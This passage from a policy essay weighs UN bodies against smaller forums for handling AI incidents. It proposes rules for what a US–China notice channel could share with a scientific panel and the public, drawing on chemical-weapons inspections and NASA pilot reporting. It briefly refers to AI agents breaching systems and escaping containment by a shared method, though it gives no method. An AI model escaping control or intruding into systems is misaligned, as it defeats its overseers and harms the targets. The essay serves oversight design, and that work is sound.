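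The opposite complaint is that 193 states cannot act quickly or keep secrets. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, said in September that the UN has a broad field of action and that the G7 and G20 could be more focused forums. In 2023 Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that international cooperation is "really clunky, slow and generally inefficient". He suggested a body that required very little of its members at first, which they could build on if an incident created the political will.

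Supporters of the UN usually defend it by citing its legitimacy. Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake, who served on the Advisory Body, wrote in the Taipei Times in 2024 that only the UN has the legitimacy to bring all the world's governments together on AI. Pavlina Pavova told CyberScoop in 2025 that the UN was the most inclusive forum for the subject. This is a fair point about who should take part, but it does not address complaints about speed.

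A small group is fast only if its members want the same thing. The United States and China agreed on their channel in September, and almost two months later it was not working. The Scientific Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach ten weeks after the attack. James Lewis doubts that the UN's new bodies will have much influence, but he thought the most important step was to give them a strong chair. A UN panel could have one without excluding anybody.

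The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the 1993 convention, has 193 members, but most of them never see the confidential details it collects. Governments declare chemical plants to it, and companies let its inspectors in. An annex to the convention limits which staff may read what, requires secrecy agreements and lets a plant cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. The organisation's record on speed is less reassuring, because although any member can demand an inspection of another at short notice, none has done so in almost 30 years.

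A UN expert group would be even smaller. Perhaps 20 people would handle its evidence, and the other states would read the conclusions. The main difficulty is persuading the United States and China to trust those 20 people, some of whom would come from the rival country.

### What could pass from the channel to a public panel

Two recent proposals deal with publishing sensitive evidence. In October 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a register of significant cyber incidents that would become public over time, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). (Yann LeCun, who did not sign, called the incidents behind their letter engineering failures.) The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to put the non-sensitive results of model tests in a public repository, in a standard format. Both ideas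 could be adapted to the notices that Washington and Beijing send each other:

| Information in a notice | Could the panel have it? | Could the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Date, level of seriousness and type of target | Yes, within a month | Yes, in a yearly table |
| Which safeguard failed | Yes, in general terms | Yes, after companies have fixed the problem |
| How the agent got in | After the repair | After the repair, in outline |
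| Company and model | Only if the sender agrees | Only if the sender agrees or has already published it |
| Network addresses and the full record of the agent's actions | Not normally | No |
| Intelligence about who gave an order | No | No |
| Details of military systems | No | No |

Intelligence services already follow a rule that the recipient of information may not pass it on without the supplier's consent, and the same rule would suit most of what the two governments exchange in the forum. Beijing could then send Washington a frank notice without worrying that it would appear in a UN report. But each government would release notices of its harmless incidents and hold back the embarrassing ones. If the two countries exchanged ten notices in a year, three of them about serious incidents, and released only the seven minor ones, the panel would report that no serious incident had occurred.

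The two governments could prevent this by agreeing in advance that the panel always receives the date, level and type of target, and that consent applies only to the other details. Scientists would then know that three serious notices existed even if they could not read them. The governments could also set a deadline of, say, 60 days, after which the next layer of detail would pass automatically unless either government objected, so that an official could not block it by doing nothing.

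Removing names from incident reports would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. In the United States, pilots have sent confidential safety reports to NASA since 1976, and NASA staff remove identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. This works because there are thousands of pilots. Only a few companies build frontier AI agents, so a reader who learned of one serious American incident in March could probably guess which company was involved. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing once a year and combining the US–China figures with reports from Britain, Australia and other countries.

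The panel should also pass information to the two governments. If it noticed that agents from two companies had escaped by the same method, it could warn both governments through the channel before telling anyone else, and publish its findings after an agreed period for repairs. Such warnings would give Washington and Beijing a reason to keep supplying the panel with information.
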